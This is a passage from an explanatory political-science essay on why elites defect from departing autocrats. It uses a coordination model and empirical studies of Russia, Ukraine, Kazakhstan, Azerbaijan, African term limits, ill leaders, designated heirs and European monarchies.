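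The coordination model shows how much doubt about a challenger's promises can matter. In the earlier example, the approaching term limit left a network with 4 units to gain or lose, so it needed a 50% chance that the challenger would win. Suppose the network now thinks that a winning challenger is as likely to break his word as to keep it, and that a broken promise would leave it no better off than staying loyal. Its expected gain from a victory falls from 4 units to 2, and the chance of victory it needs rises to two-thirds. If a broken promise would instead mean losing 4 units to the new president, the expected gain is zero, and no chance of victory is high enough to justify joining.

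Networks join anyway because the patron they know is leaving, and his heir's promises are no easier to enforce than the challenger's. So they look for whichever candidate seems least able to hurt them. That was part of Putin's appeal in 1999 and of Tokayev's in 2019. But a president doesn't stay weak, because anyone who holds the office attracts a network.

Within about a year of Putin's election, two media owners were in exile and had lost their channels, although one had backed him and the other had opposed him. Boris Berezovsky, a business owner, had great influence over ORT, one of the television channels that had helped Putin in 1999. By the summer of 2000 he was publicly criticising Putin's plans to weaken the governors, and by the end of the year he had left Russia to avoid prosecution. He soon sold his share of ORT and never returned. Vladimir Gusinsky, whose channel NTV had opposed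 Putin, spent a few days in jail in June 2000, went abroad, and lost control of NTV the following April.

Putin's treatment of Berezovsky was only partly a betrayal, since Berezovsky attacked him in public before his downfall. Other backers, such as Roman Abramovich, prospered for many years. So did some former opponents. Yuri Luzhkov, the mayor of Moscow and one of Primakov's main allies, made peace with Putin and remained mayor until 2010. Backing Putin in 1999 seems to have mattered less than accepting his terms afterwards.

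Putin kept his promise to Yeltsin. His first decree as acting president gave former presidents immunity, and Yeltsin lived undisturbed until his death in 2007. But a new president risks little by keeping a promise to a sick, retired predecessor, who can't threaten him the way a rich backer with a television station can.

Ilham Aliyev waited two years after succeeding his father, Heydar, as president of Azerbaijan before moving against two of his ministers. In October 2005, shortly before a parliamentary election, police arrested the health minister, Ali Insanov, and the economic development minister, Farhad Aliyev (no relation). The authorities accused them of plotting a coup with an exiled politician, and courts later gave them long prison terms, mainly for corruption. Insanov had helped found the ruling party and led one of the strongest regional networks in Heydar's coalition. He had supported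 Ilham's succession, presumably expecting to keep his place.

Ramiz Mehdiyev, who had run the presidential staff under Heydar since the 1990s, lasted much longer. Ilham Aliyev kept him until 2019, then retired him with honours. In October 2025 a court put Mehdiyev, by then 87, under house arrest on charges that included treason. His case shows why kept promises are hard to count, since an observer in 2018 would have listed him as a backer whom Ilham had treated well.

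The Central Asian successors moved faster against the security men who had helped them. In Turkmenistan, Akmurad Rejepov, the head of the presidential guard, was widely credited with putting Berdimuhamedov in power. The new president sacked him after about five months, and Rejepov went to prison. Mirziyoyev removed Uzbekistan's long-serving security chief, Rustam Inoyatov, in early 2018. Backers who can install a president can also install a replacement, so those who contribute most to a succession may have the most to fear from the new president.

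Outgoing presidents try to protect themselves with laws. OSW describes how Russia's 2020 amendments moved former presidents' immunity from an ordinary statute into the constitution and made former presidents members of the upper house for life. Kazakhstan's constitution had also given Nazarbayev special status, but in June 2022 Tokayev held a referendum on a package of amendments that removed it, and 77% of voters approved.

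## Who defects and what they stand to lose

Histories of successions are mostly about people who changed sides, because those people went on to become presidents, ministers or exiles. They contain much less about the officials in similar positions who stayed loyal. In 2004, for example, some business owners paid for Yushchenko's campaign but many others stayed with Kuchma's chosen successor, so a researcher has to count both groups to find out whether owning a business makes people more likely to defect.

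### Politicians who left United Russia

Reuter and Szakonyi (2019), in *Elite Defection under Autocracy*, followed candidates of Russia's ruling party, United Russia, from one regional election to the next. They started with all 117,834 candidacies for regional legislatures between 1999 and 2016 and picked out people who had run for United Russia and then ran again in the same region within six years. They counted a person as a defector if they ran the second time as an independent or for another party. After dropping 21 cases in which the party seemed to have pushed the person out, they had 4,291 pairs of candidacies and 320 defections, a rate of 7.5%.

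Politicians with resources of their own did leave more readily. According to Reuter and Szakonyi's appendix, candidates who had once won a seat as an independent were nearly four percentage points more likely to defect than otherwise similar candidates. Those who ran a company were about two points more likely to defect, but this was true only of private companies. Directors of state-owned firms were, if anything, less likely to defect than other candidates. Both jobs bring money and local standing, but the state can fire the directors of its own firms.

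Candidates who ran in a district under their own name also defected more often than those on a party list. Reuter and Szakonyi estimate a 12% chance of defection for district candidates and 2.5% for list candidates. The gap shrinks to three or four percentage points in models that add regional characteristics, so its size is uncertain, but district candidates are more likely to defect in all of them.

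All this fits the coordination model. A politician who can win without the party has less to lose by leaving it (a lower k), and a rival may also offer him more (a higher b). The data can't separate the two effects.

Candidates who had won their first election were about nine percentage points less likely to defect than those who had lost, a large difference given an average defection rate of 7.5%. Winners had a seat to protect, but the party may also have had little interest in renominating losers, and a loser who then ran as an independent would count as a defector. The check for expulsions might miss candidates whom the party had quietly left off its list.

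Defections were also more common where party insiders could be less sure of a reward. For every additional tenth of leadership posts that United Russia gave to other parties, about one more candidate in a hundred defected. This held when Reuter and Szakonyi controlled for the number of opposition protests in each region. They conclude that autocrats face a trade-off, because posts used to win over the opposition cannot go to insiders.

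Only one of the estimates has much to do with departing patrons. Defections were about two points more common in regions where the type of governor had changed. Reuter and Szakonyi included this as a control variable, not to test the lame-duck theory. Governors can also leave without warning, so we can't tell from this figure whether politicians defected because they had seen the change coming.

They tested for cascades using 102 elections for which they knew how many people had defected before the previous election. Each earlier defection was associated with 0.34 more defections before the next election, but with controls the estimate fell to between 0.18 and 0.25 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Regional elections are usually about five years apart, so this is a poor test of the cascades in the coordination model, which could be over in weeks.

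United Russia also tended to get a lower vote in elections preceded by more defections, with a typical difference in the number of defections corresponding to about three percentage points. If the defections caused the lower vote, each one made the next less risky, as in the example of the ten networks. But politicians may equally have left because they expected the party to do badly, and Reuter and Szakonyi warn against reading too much into the figure.

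Leaving United Russia is a much smaller step than breaking with a president. A factory owner who runs as an independent in his home district can stay loyal to Putin. The method also misses people who left the party without running again. More than three-quarters of United Russia's candidacies had no second run to compare them with, and some of those candidates may have quit politics because they had lost faith in the party.

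### Voters who turned away from the party

Election records don't show what anyone believed about United Russia's prospects. *Who Defects?* (Hale and Colton, 2017) uses a panel survey, which questions the same people more than once. The survey measured each person's support for the party in 2008, when it was at its strongest, and again shortly after many of its supporters deserted it in 2011–12. A survey taken only in 2012 would have relied on people's memories of whom they supported four years earlier, and people tend to adjust such memories.

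The respondents in this survey were ordinary voters, not governors, deputies or business owners. Their answers are evidence about the public, whose mood elites try to judge, but only indirect evidence about the elites.

Hale and Colton found support for two ways that one person's departure can lead to another's. In an informational cascade, people learn from others' departures that the regime is weaker or worse than they had thought. In a reputational cascade, people already have doubts but keep quiet until enough others have spoken up that doing the same no longer makes them look odd or disloyal.

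People who turned away early and eagerly tended to be less socially vulnerable (a lower k in the model) and believed the party had less public support than other people thought it had (a higher q). They also relied more on other people to make sense of events, as one would expect if the cascade was partly informational, and they came from more mixed communities. One possible reason is that people in mixed communities can more easily find others who agree with them. The mass media, including social media, seem to have played little part.

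Beliefs about the party's support may be a result of defection as well as a cause, because someone who has given up on a party may then start to notice others who have. Voters also risk much less than elites do. A pensioner who stops supporting United Russia has no factory to lose and can't expect to run a ministry if the opposition wins. The finding that carries over best to elites is that people who could leave without losing much went first, since Reuter and Szakonyi found the same among politicians.

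### What a change of president was worth to a firm

Neither of these studies puts a value on what was at stake. *The Productivity Consequences of Political Turnover* (Earle and Gehlbach 2015) comes closer by measuring how Ukrainian factories fared after the Orange Revolution brought Yushchenko to power. Earle and Gehlbach (2016) explain in a policy brief that Ukrainian owners depended on patrons in government for contracts, subsidies, permits and the safety of their property. Yushchenko replaced every regional governor, as all Ukrainian presidents do, according to Earle and Gehlbach's summary of their article, *How Political Turnover Affects Economic Performance* (2015). Governors have great influence over which local businesses get land and permits.

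The data cover 7,684 manufacturing firms, with figures for 1989 and every year from 1992 to 2007. Earle and Gehlbach didn't know which owners had supported which candidate, so they used each firm's location instead. Yushchenko's share of the vote in December 2004 ranged from about 4% in Donetsk to 96% in Ternopil. Earle and Gehlbach compared how productivity (the output a firm gets from a given amount of labour and capital) changed after 2004 in regions that had voted for him and regions that had voted against him. They controlled for each firm's earlier trend and for anything that affected a whole industry in a given year, such as a fall in the price of steel.

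Productivity in the most pro-Yushchenko region rose by about 17 percentage points relative to the most hostile one. For comparison, Earle and two colleagues had earlier estimated that privatising a Ukrainian firm raised its productivity by about 12%. Productivity in the two kinds of region had not been diverging before 2004. By 2007 the gap was more than 20 points, though with a wide margin of error. The result depends on removing each firm's trend. Without that step, the gap is about 11 points and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. These details come from the 2014 working paper, and the journal version reports the same main finding.

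Connections seem to explain the gap better than general economic policy does. Location made almost no difference among small firms. But in the most hostile regions, firms with more than 150 employees lost about a fifth of their productivity relative to small ones. The gap between regions was more than twice as large for makers of machinery and transport equipment, which Earle and Gehlbach use as a stand-in for government suppliers. If a general policy such as freer trade had caused the gap, one might also expect exports or foreign investment to have grown faster in Yushchenko's regions, but neither did.

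Surprisingly, oligarchs don't clearly stand out. Firms whose owners had a representative in government or parliament appear to have been more exposed, but the estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence, partly because only 243 firms were in this group. Earle and Gehlbach think some oligarchs may have found it fairly easy to make new connections. If so, the richest owners could safely stay with Yanukovych until the end and make peace with the winner afterwards, which is roughly what Pinchuk's group and several others did.

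Measures of productivity also omit much of what an owner can lose. Yushchenko's government talked loudly about taking back companies that the state had sold too cheaply, and Rinat Akhmetov left the country for a time during an investigation. The authorities eventually seized only two enterprises, but an owner who loses a steel mill loses all of it, even if the mill becomes more productive under the next owner.

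If a firm's region indicates which side it was on, the disadvantage of western firms under Kuchma is a rough measure of the model's k, the penalty for opposing a president who survives. Any advantage they had under Yushchenko is a rough measure of b, the reward for having backed a challenger who wins. The 17-point swing is then roughly b + k. The stakes are therefore large, but the threshold k/(b + k) depends on how that total divides between b and k, which can't be determined from the swing alone.

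Earle and Gehlbach tried to find out whether Yushchenko had favoured the west or merely stopped favouring the east. Before 2004, western firms were about a quarter less productive than eastern ones in the same industry. Afterwards the difference seems to have narrowed, and business confidence rose in Lviv without falling in Kyiv, Kharkiv or Odesa. They cautiously conclude that western firms began to get support previously reserved for the east. This evidence is weak because the comparison lacks the controls that make their main result convincing, and the narrowing could be due to chance.

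If they are right, b was small, and owners had little selfish reason to take risks for Yushchenko. Yet many of them helped him. They may have hoped for more than equal treatment, or feared Yanukovych too much to stay loyal. Some may simply have wanted Yushchenko to win.

### Officials under Tokayev

A Ukrainian governor could expect to lose his post under any new president, but most officials in Kazakhstan turned out to have much less to fear when Tokayev replaced Nazarbayev. *The Double Bind of Successors*, a conference paper from August 2026, uses data on 173 regional governors (akims) appointed between 2013 and 2024. It compares Nazarbayev's last years in office with 2019 to 2021, when Tokayev was president but Nazarbayev still had great influence, and with the period after the violence of January 2022.

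The paper argues that a successor needs competent administrators but also has to deal with powerful people who owe their careers to someone else. Between 2019 and 2021, Tokayev appointed more akims with experience in central government. After January 2022, he relied much less on senior figures from the Nazarbayev era and chose younger people who also had that experience.

The timing suggests that Tokayev waited until he was strong enough to act. But from October 2019 he needed Nazarbayev's agreement to appoint governors, so his early choices may not reflect what he wanted. Ageing could also explain some of the later change, since men who were already senior in 2013 were nine years older by 2022.

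Tokayev left much of the old system in place. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, almost all ministers and heads of local government in 2024 were managers trained under Nazarbayev, and many of the security chiefs had risen from more junior jobs in the same agencies. *Change for the sake of continuity?*, a study of relations between ruler and elite from 2019 to 2023, found that Tokayev managed officials much as Nazarbayev had. These findings are compatible with a sharp fall in senior Nazarbayev-era appointments, because a president can remove the top officials and promote those below them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Tokayev, now 73, has become the oldest figure in the system after removing Nazarbayev's old men.

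For a deputy governor, the fall of his boss's patron may have been an opportunity. The coordination model treats each network as a single player, but members of the same network can have opposite interests in a succession. A senior official who might lose everything needs juniors to carry out his orders, and those juniors may want his job.

Kazakhstan's practice of moving akims between posts probably made this easier. Hazell (2025) studied the careers of akims between 1997 and 2022 and found no link between how well they performed and how often the president moved them. He argues that frequent moves stop officials from building their own networks and free up posts for juniors. He adds that most of those who move can count on another senior job. These akims resemble United Russia's list candidates, who owed their seats to the party and rarely left it.

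This may partly explain why no large network defended Nazarbayev in January 2022. Officials who had no power base outside the state and could expect to keep their careers under Tokayev had little to gain from a fight. But the appointment data don't record what any akim did that month.

### Fear, reward, conviction and local popularity

An elected mayor in western Ukraine might have had four reasons to back Yushchenko in 2004, any of which would have led her to make the same endorsement at the same time. She could have feared what the Donetsk networks would do to local businesses if Yanukovych won, hoped for a post in Kyiv, or believed that Ukraine belonged closer to Europe. Her own voters would also probably have turned on her if she had supported Yanukovych.

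Earle and Gehlbach's data can't separate interest from conviction, because the places whose firms stood to gain from a Yushchenko victory were nearly the same as the places where most people wanted him to win. They suggest that some of the eastern owners who paid for Yanukovych's campaign may have shared his views on language and Russia. They also tested whether closer ties with Europe had simply helped western firms. After they allowed for differences between the west, south, east and centre of the country, a gap of about 14 points remained between the most and least friendly regions. That strengthens the case that firms gained or lost through favouritism after the election, but it doesn't show what motivated their owners before it.

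Reuter and Szakonyi's data show more clearly who could leave United Russia than why anyone wanted to. A former independent with a loyal following might leave out of ambition, fear or principle. The best evidence about reward in the data is that defections were more common where the profitability of firms connected to the party had fallen. A politician acting on principle would have had no particular reason to respond to those firms' profits. Voters might have turned against the party at the same time, but the estimate controls for regional growth and the party's vote in the previous election, so reward does seem to have played some part.

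Local popularity explains defection less well in these data. The party's earlier vote in a region was only weakly related to defection, and in several models the relationship disappeared. But that vote was usually about five years old when candidates decided whether to stay, so it is a rough guide to what they thought of their chances. Candidates who had won their own districts by large margins were less likely to leave, though Reuter and Szakonyi say they don't know how to interpret this. A big win can mean that voters like the candidate, who could then manage without the party, or that they like the party.

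Hale and Colton get closest to motives because they asked people for their opinions. Enthusiasm for democracy explained little about who left, which is evidence against democratic conviction as a motive but doesn't rule out others, such as disgust at ballot stuffing. Some people also hide their real opinions from interviewers. *Authoritarian Rallying as Reputational Cascade?* (Hale 2021), a later study of how Russians rallied to Putin after the annexation of Crimea in 2014, treated people who sincerely rallied separately from those who were pretending. This would be much harder to do with governors, who would have good reason to assume that the security services could read their answers.

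Whether and when officials defect may be better evidence of their motives than what they tell interviewers. Appointed officials don't face voters, so if they defect as often as elected ones in the same town, local popularity can't be the main reason. Officials who fear an heir can be expected to defect soon after the president names him, even if the challenger's chances are only moderate. Those who want a reward would do better to wait until the challenger looks likely to win. Those with strong convictions might join the challenger when his chances are poor and stay after he has lost.

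A study of this kind would need the date on which each official changed sides, in a place where everyone knew the patron was leaving. None of the four data sets on defectors, firms and akims has that. Melnikov points out in *Connections and Political Survival in Personalist Autocracies* that research on patronage and careers has mostly dealt with countries run by a strong party, especially China. For now, the only evidence comes from individual histories. The politicians who opposed Kuchma in 2001, long before his term ended, seem to have acted more from conviction than those who left him in the last week of November 2004. But some of them, including Tymoshenko, had already fallen out with him and had little left to lose.

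## Statistics on term limits, heirs and leadership change

If elites elsewhere desert departing presidents as they did in Ukraine, ruling parties should do worse in elections that the sitting president doesn't contest. *African Elections as Vehicles for Change* (Cheeseman 2010) found this pattern in Africa, where opposition parties were almost four times more likely to win these "open-seat" elections than ones in which the president stood.

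Ruling parties could still keep most open seats at that ratio, because Cheeseman also describes government defeats in multiparty Africa as extremely rare. If oppositions beat one sitting president in ten, for example, they would win just under four open seats in ten.

Maltz (2007), in *The Case for Presidential Term Limits*, looked beyond Africa, covering 92 countries between 1992 and 2006, and concluded that term limits tend to bring a different party to power. According to the constitutional lawyers Dixon and Landau, these were nearly all the presidential and semi-presidential systems with more than two million people and a minimum of political openness. Maltz's two examples are Croatia in 2000 and Kenya in 2002. Croatia is a doubtful example because the seat opened when President Franjo Tuđman died in December 1999.

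Kenya fits much better. President Daniel arap Moi had reached his term limit and chose Uhuru Kenyatta, the inexperienced son of the country's first president, as the ruling party's candidate. Several senior politicians Moi had passed over, including Raila Odinga, left the party and backed the opposition's Mwai Kibaki, who won about twice as many votes as Kenyatta.

### Defection or a lost personal vote?

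A ruling party could lose an open seat even if every minister and business owner stayed loyal. Some people vote for a president because they like him, he is famous, or he comes from their region, and his successor may not inherit those votes. *Africa's Lame Ducks* attributes the opposition's better chances to a smaller "incumbency advantage", a term that can cover this personal following as well as control of the state. But an outgoing president usually still controls the police and the budget on election day. If his party does worse anyway, either his personal following mattered or officials had stopped using the state's resources to help the party.

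The two explanations are hard to separate even in a single country. Odinga had a large following of his own, so his defection from Moi's party also moved votes. A good test would compare open seats where the ruling party stayed united with those where senior figures left. If united ruling parties lost nearly as often as divided ones, defection would explain little.

Tanzania is some evidence that a president's exit isn't enough to cause trouble. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's *The Advantages – and Drawbacks – of Presidential Term Limits*, term limits have lasted there unchallenged because the dominant party has well-established procedures for replacing its leaders. An ambitious official in such a party can expect it to keep handing out jobs after the president leaves, and he may later get his own turn as president.

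Open seats also don't occur at random. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) found that a third of leaders who reached the end of their permitted terms tried to stay, and about half did when the strongest democracies are excluded. None of those who tried simply ignored the constitution, and about two-thirds tried to amend it. Presidents who do leave are therefore more likely to come from countries where courts, rivals or voters could have stopped them from staying. Oppositions there would probably have had better chances against a sitting president too, so the president's departure may not explain all of the fourfold difference.

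The size of the difference may also have changed since 2010. Cheeseman and colleagues later argued in *Ghana: The Ebbing Power of Incumbency* that incumbents were losing their advantage in African elections. But Michigan State University (2026) reviewed the continent's 2025 elections and concluded that incumbents continued to thrive, citing the re-election of Paul Biya in Cameroon and a fourth term for Alassane Ouattara in Côte d'Ivoire.

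### Leaders who are seriously ill

Illness provides a cleaner test than term limits because leaders can't choose whether they fall ill. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, used it to test a theory close to Hale's. In their theory, an established leader has already removed the supporters she distrusts and will keep the rest, but a new leader may replace them.

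Suppose the present leader will live to the next period with probability h, and a new leader would keep a supporter with probability g. A supporter who stays loyal keeps his place with probability h + (1 − h)g. If he helps a challenger take over, he keeps it with probability g. The advantage of loyalty is the difference, h(1 − g), which is proportional to the leader's chance of survival and falls to zero if she is certain to die before the next period.

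Researchers can't know what a dictator's ministers had heard about his health, so Bueno de Mesquita and Smith read the obituaries of leaders who died within ten years of leaving office. They separated chronic illnesses, which people close to the leader would probably have noticed, from sudden ones. Their main analysis covers 1,473 leaders, of whom 1,220 lost office through domestic politics.

Compared with a healthy leader, the risk of removal in the year of death was nearly four times as high for leaders who died of a chronic illness and about two and a half times as high for those who died of other natural causes. The estimates imply that the risk had already roughly doubled a year before a death from chronic illness.

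Economic growth was about a percentage point higher than usual in the year before a leader died of a chronic illness. This is evidence against the explanation that sick leaders fall because they govern badly rather than because of expectations. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith think these leaders spend more and liberalise to keep supporters who have begun to doubt them.

The case for a loss of loyalty is weaker than the fourfold figure suggests. The count of regular removals includes retirements, so a president who stepped down to be treated for cancer is counted the same way as one whose party forced him out. Coups and revolts can't be confused with retirements, and the estimated effect of illness on them was almost identical whether or not insiders could have seen the illness coming. Neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. If supporters were acting on their expectations,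 foreseeable illnesses should have raised the risk of coups and revolts more. The estimates are also too imprecise to establish that illness threatens autocrats more than it threatens democratic leaders.

### Regimes after a leader's death

Regimes usually survive a leader's death in office. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) studied all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases the same group was still in power under the same basic rules a year later, and in 76% after five years, according to their summary in Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016). Coups took place in only 6% of the years in which a leader died.

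Most highly personalised dictatorships survived the leader's death, although they had no strong party or army to manage the succession. They collapsed in 22% of cases, compared with 6% for other dictatorships. An interview in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) similarly puts the survival rate of personalist regimes at about 80%.

These figures are evidence against the simple claim that succession brings down regimes. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain them by the incentives of the surviving elites, who had chosen to support the dead leader and could lose their privileges in a fight over who replaces him. They can keep those privileges if they quickly agree on a successor, as the elites of Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan did.

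But the 79 cases leave out every dying leader whose supporters removed him first. The autocrats who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left in other ways, so they were unusually good at keeping elites loyal. Elites might often abandon a dying ruler and still unite quickly when one dies in office.

A regime can also survive while many of the late leader's friends lose their positions, and a minister deciding whom to support cares mostly about his own. Hale counts a president as ousted if his network loses power, whereas Kendall-Taylor and Frantz ask whether the ruling group and its rules remain.

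Comparing a leader's death with other kinds of exit makes death look safer for the regime than it is. Only 43% of regimes lasted a year after other kinds of exit, but those exits included coups and revolts, many of which were attempts to destroy the regime. It would be more useful to compare a regime's risk of falling in the year after a leader's death with its risk in an ordinary year.

Kokkonen and Sundell made roughly this comparison for European monarchies, in a study of 28 states over 800 years that Opalo (2020) presents in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*. They used the natural deaths of monarchs, whose timing rivals didn't choose, and found that successions substantially increased the risk of civil war. The risk was smaller where the eldest son inherited the throne. Medieval kingdoms differ too much from modern dictatorships to compare directly,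 but a vacancy can be dangerous even when nobody has forced the ruler out.

### The crown-prince problem

Rulers can try to prevent a succession struggle by naming an heir, but the heir may become a rival. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem in 1952. The heir has a reason to seize power early, since the ruler may change her mind or outlive him.

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that inheritance by the eldest son can prevent a succession struggle and make the heir less dangerous. Everybody knows who comes next, so elites can expect the regime to keep rewarding them. The son is also young enough to wait, while a brother of about the ruler's age may have to seize the throne to enjoy it for long.

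Later writers added that the heir might protect the ruler. A vice president who expects to inherit the presidency has good reason to warn the president of a plot, and plotters would have to defeat both of them. On this view, the heir's ambition helps the ruler, at least while the heir thinks his position is safe.

### Zhou's model of a ruler and an heir

Zhou (2021), in *Last step to the throne*, models an heir who isn't sure he will inherit. The ruler's chance of dying rises each period. The heir's power, S, is also his probability of success if he tries to seize the throne. He can build up power quickly or slowly, and then he either rebels or waits. If he waits, the ruler decides whether to dismiss him.

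If the ruler dies first, the heir takes over with probability S + w, capped at 1, where w is the protection that law or custom gives him. He gains R by becoming ruler and loses b if he fails or is dismissed.

In a simple example, R and b are both 10, S is 0.4 and w is 0.3. Rebelling is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10, or −2. If the ruler dies naturally, the heir's position is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10, or 4, so an heir who expects her to die soon should wait. Being dismissed is worth −10, so if he is sure that she is about to dismiss him, he does better to rebel, although he will probably lose.

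The ruler knows this and becomes less willing to let him grow stronger. Fear on both sides can therefore start a conflict between them, even if the heir would have been content to wait. Zhou counts 27 crown princes in Chinese history since 221 BC who lost the title. The ruler who dismissed them, or the next ruler, later executed 21 of them.

When a healthy ruler names a weak heir, the model has three phases. At first the heir is harmless and gathers power as fast as he can. Once he is strong enough to worry the ruler, he slows down and tries to avoid attention. Conflict is most likely in this middle phase, and if she stays healthy for a long time, keeping quiet may no longer be enough to prevent it. Near the end of her life, she has little to gain from dismissing him, because she also cares what happens to the regime and no longer has time to prepare another heir.

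This seems to contradict the finding that leaders are in more danger when close to death, but in Zhou's model only the heir can rebel. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith studied the loyalty of all the leader's important supporters, many of whom might lose their places under the heir. A dying ruler could therefore be safe from the heir but still in danger from the heir's rivals.

In the model, stronger legal protection usually makes conflict less likely because it gives the heir less reason to rebel. Zhou's Chinese data fit this. Sons of an empress had a stronger customary claim than other princes, and 4 of the 46 named as heirs (about 9%) came into conflict with the ruler, compared with about 20% of other heirs. However, the empress's family could also have made her son safer, which would have little to do with the custom.

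A fixed order of succession can cause trouble because the ruler can't choose when to name an heir. Zhou's example is Saudi Arabia, where King Salman took the throne in 2015 with a crown prince whom the previous king had put in line. Salman removed him within months, and two years later replaced the next crown prince with his own 31-year-old son. Salman may have feared powerful heirs, but he may also just have wanted his son to be king. The model leaves out the second motive, since its ruler doesn't care which heir succeeds her.

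### European monarchs and their successors

The best statistical evidence for Tullock's argument comes from Kokkonen and Sundell's *Delivering Stability* (2014), which compares three ways of choosing a successor, using data on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. The throne passed to the ruler's eldest son (primogeniture), to the ruler's next brother, or to someone elected by elites, usually from the royal family.

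| | Eldest son | Election | Next brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Lost the throne to domestic rivals | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign in years | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age gap to successor in years | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |

Strong kingdoms might have been the ones that adopted primogeniture, so Kokkonen and Sundell also compared periods within the 12 states that changed their succession rules. The risk of overthrow was still about 66% lower for monarchs under primogeniture than for elected ones. Under inheritance by brothers, the risk was about 2.6 times as high as under election, which suggests that an heir of the ruler's own age can be worse than no clear heir.

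One of their coding rules probably exaggerates the benefit of primogeniture. They counted a succession law only if at least one succession had followed it and the new monarch had survived his first year. If a king decreed that his son should inherit, and the son lost the throne within months, the case wouldn't count as a failure of primogeniture. It makes sense to exclude laws that were never put into practice, but some may have failed to take effect because elites fought them.

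Kokkonen and Sundell also found that monarchs succeeded by brothers were at least four times as likely to have been overthrown as those succeeded by sons. They treat this as support for Tullock but warn that the overthrow could determine who succeeds, since a rebel who removes a king is unlikely to crown the king's son.

Krishnarajan, Moller and Sundell studied 27 European monarchies between 1000 and 1799 and found that brothers and sisters, as well as children, helped protect monarchs from elites and foreign powers. Perhaps a brother is a useful ally as long as he isn't next in line.

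### Sons, parties and vice presidents

Jason Brownlee's *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2007) covers 258 rulers since the Second World War who weren't monarchs and had held power for at least three years. Hereditary succession was a real possibility in only 22 cases. Of these 22 rulers, seven had come to power before the ruling party existed. Five of them groomed a son, and all five sons took office. Only three of the other 15, whose parties came first, managed to install a son.

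Brownlee argues that elites accept a ruler's son as successor when they have no tested way of choosing anyone else. If a party has already picked one leader, they can expect it to pick another. This fits the idea of a focal point, but there are few cases. Brownlee also left out Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania and Saddam Hussein of Iraq, who were grooming sons when they fell, because those plans hadn't directly caused their removal. That is reasonable for a study of how elites choose successors, but it means the five successes can't be used to show that having a son as heir keeps a ruler safe.

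Inheriting an office doesn't guarantee the loyalty of the previous leader's supporters. *The Rise Predicts the Fall* (Sudduth and Bell 2018) gives the example of Isabel Perón, the wife and vice president of Argentina's president Juan Perón. She succeeded him when he died in 1974 and lost power to a coup less than two years later. Sudduth and Bell argue that a leader who overthrows a whole regime has shown how strong his supporters are, while an heir has had no chance to do so. An heir's first years may therefore be a second period of doubt, following the one under the lame duck.

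Meng's *Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession in Dictatorial Regimes*, presented at the New Economic School in Moscow, examines autocratic successions between 1946 and 2015. Hereditary succession was very rare, and having a ruling party didn't strongly predict a peaceful handover. In *Winning the Game of Thrones*, Meng (2021) argues that constitutional rules matter more than heirs or parties. Such a rule works only if it makes a coup against the present leader less likely and gives the successor enough power to take office.

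In *Countering Coups* (2017), Frantz and Stein similarly found that dictators in countries with succession rules faced fewer coup attempts. They argue that the rules give some elites more to gain from waiting than from plotting, so those who still plot have fewer allies.

Zimbabwe's Robert Mugabe lost power even though he had a constitutional successor. In November 2017 he sacked his vice president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, to clear the way for his wife, Grace. The army sided with Mnangagwa, who took Mugabe's place. The vice presidency may have helped Mugabe while Mnangagwa expected to succeed him, but it became dangerous once Mnangagwa lost that hope.

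### When elites leave resistance to one another

Rulers often gather personal power even though the people around them could stop them. One possible reason is free riding. If the ruler can't arrest ministers at will, every minister is safer, including those who did nothing to restrain him. But only the ministers who confront him risk prison, so each would rather someone else did.

Increasing the number of powerful people around the ruler can make this worse. Suppose one person's resistance is enough to stop him, and each person gains five times as much from stopping him as they lose by resisting. In equilibrium, each person faces a one-in-five chance that nobody else resists. With two such people, each fails to resist 20% of the time, and the ruler meets no resistance 4% of the time. With ten, those figures rise to about 84% and about 17%.

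Coup attempts in autocracies since 1946 fit this pattern. Officers tried to replace the leader less often where the ruling party was strong, and party officials tried less often where the army was strong. Party officials made more attempts where the army relied heavily on armoured vehicles, which are slow and awkward in a quick coup. The officials may have acted because they could no longer count on the officers to do so.

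Mistrust could produce much the same pattern. A general may do nothing because he thinks the party will act, or because he fears it would side with the ruler against him. The second reason is a coordination problem like the one in Hale's theory. The armoured vehicles are slightly better evidence for free riding, because they make it harder for the army to start a coup but not obviously harder to defend the president against one.

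Free riding should matter less once a ruler is leaving and a challenger has appeared, because a new president can reward his backers and exclude those who waited. So elites who stood by for years while a president gathered power could desert him quickly when he is about to leave.

### Why secure leaders distort the comparisons

Most of these studies compare leaders who chose, or were able to choose, different arrangements. *Render unto Caesar just a little bit longer* found that abolishing term limits was associated with a reduction of over 40% in a leader's risk of removal. A gap that large could appear even if abolishing the limits had no effect.

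Suppose 100 strong presidents each have a 10% chance of falling and 100 weak ones each have a 50% chance, and that 70 of the strong and 30 of the weak manage to abolish their term limits. About 22 of the 100 who abolished the limits will fall, compared with 38 of the 100 who kept them. Abolition therefore seems to cut the risk by 42%, even though it didn't change any president's chance of falling.

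Comparing a country with itself at different times doesn't fully remove the problem, because a president is most likely to get the constitution changed when he is already strong, as Yanukovych was in 2010.

Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, tested whether the same is true of naming a successor. He trained a statistical model on economic and political data to estimate the risk of a successful coup in each country and year, then compared that risk with whether autocracies had a vice president. In data on 102 countries from 1961 to 2006, a rise of ten percentage points in coup risk went with a fall of about four to five and a half points in the chance of having a vice president. That is a fairly large difference, since only about 20% of the observations had one. If he is right, autocrats name successors when they are already secure, and the low number of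 coups against them may have little to do with the successor.

Sharman's example of El Salvador suggests another explanation. Officers overthrew the government in October 1979, and the new junta suspended the vice presidency. The model's estimate of coup risk then peaked at 45% in 1980. El Salvador lost the office because of a coup, not because a threatened president had decided that a deputy was too dangerous. If many of the cases are like this, the result mainly reflects the damage that coups do to constitutions.

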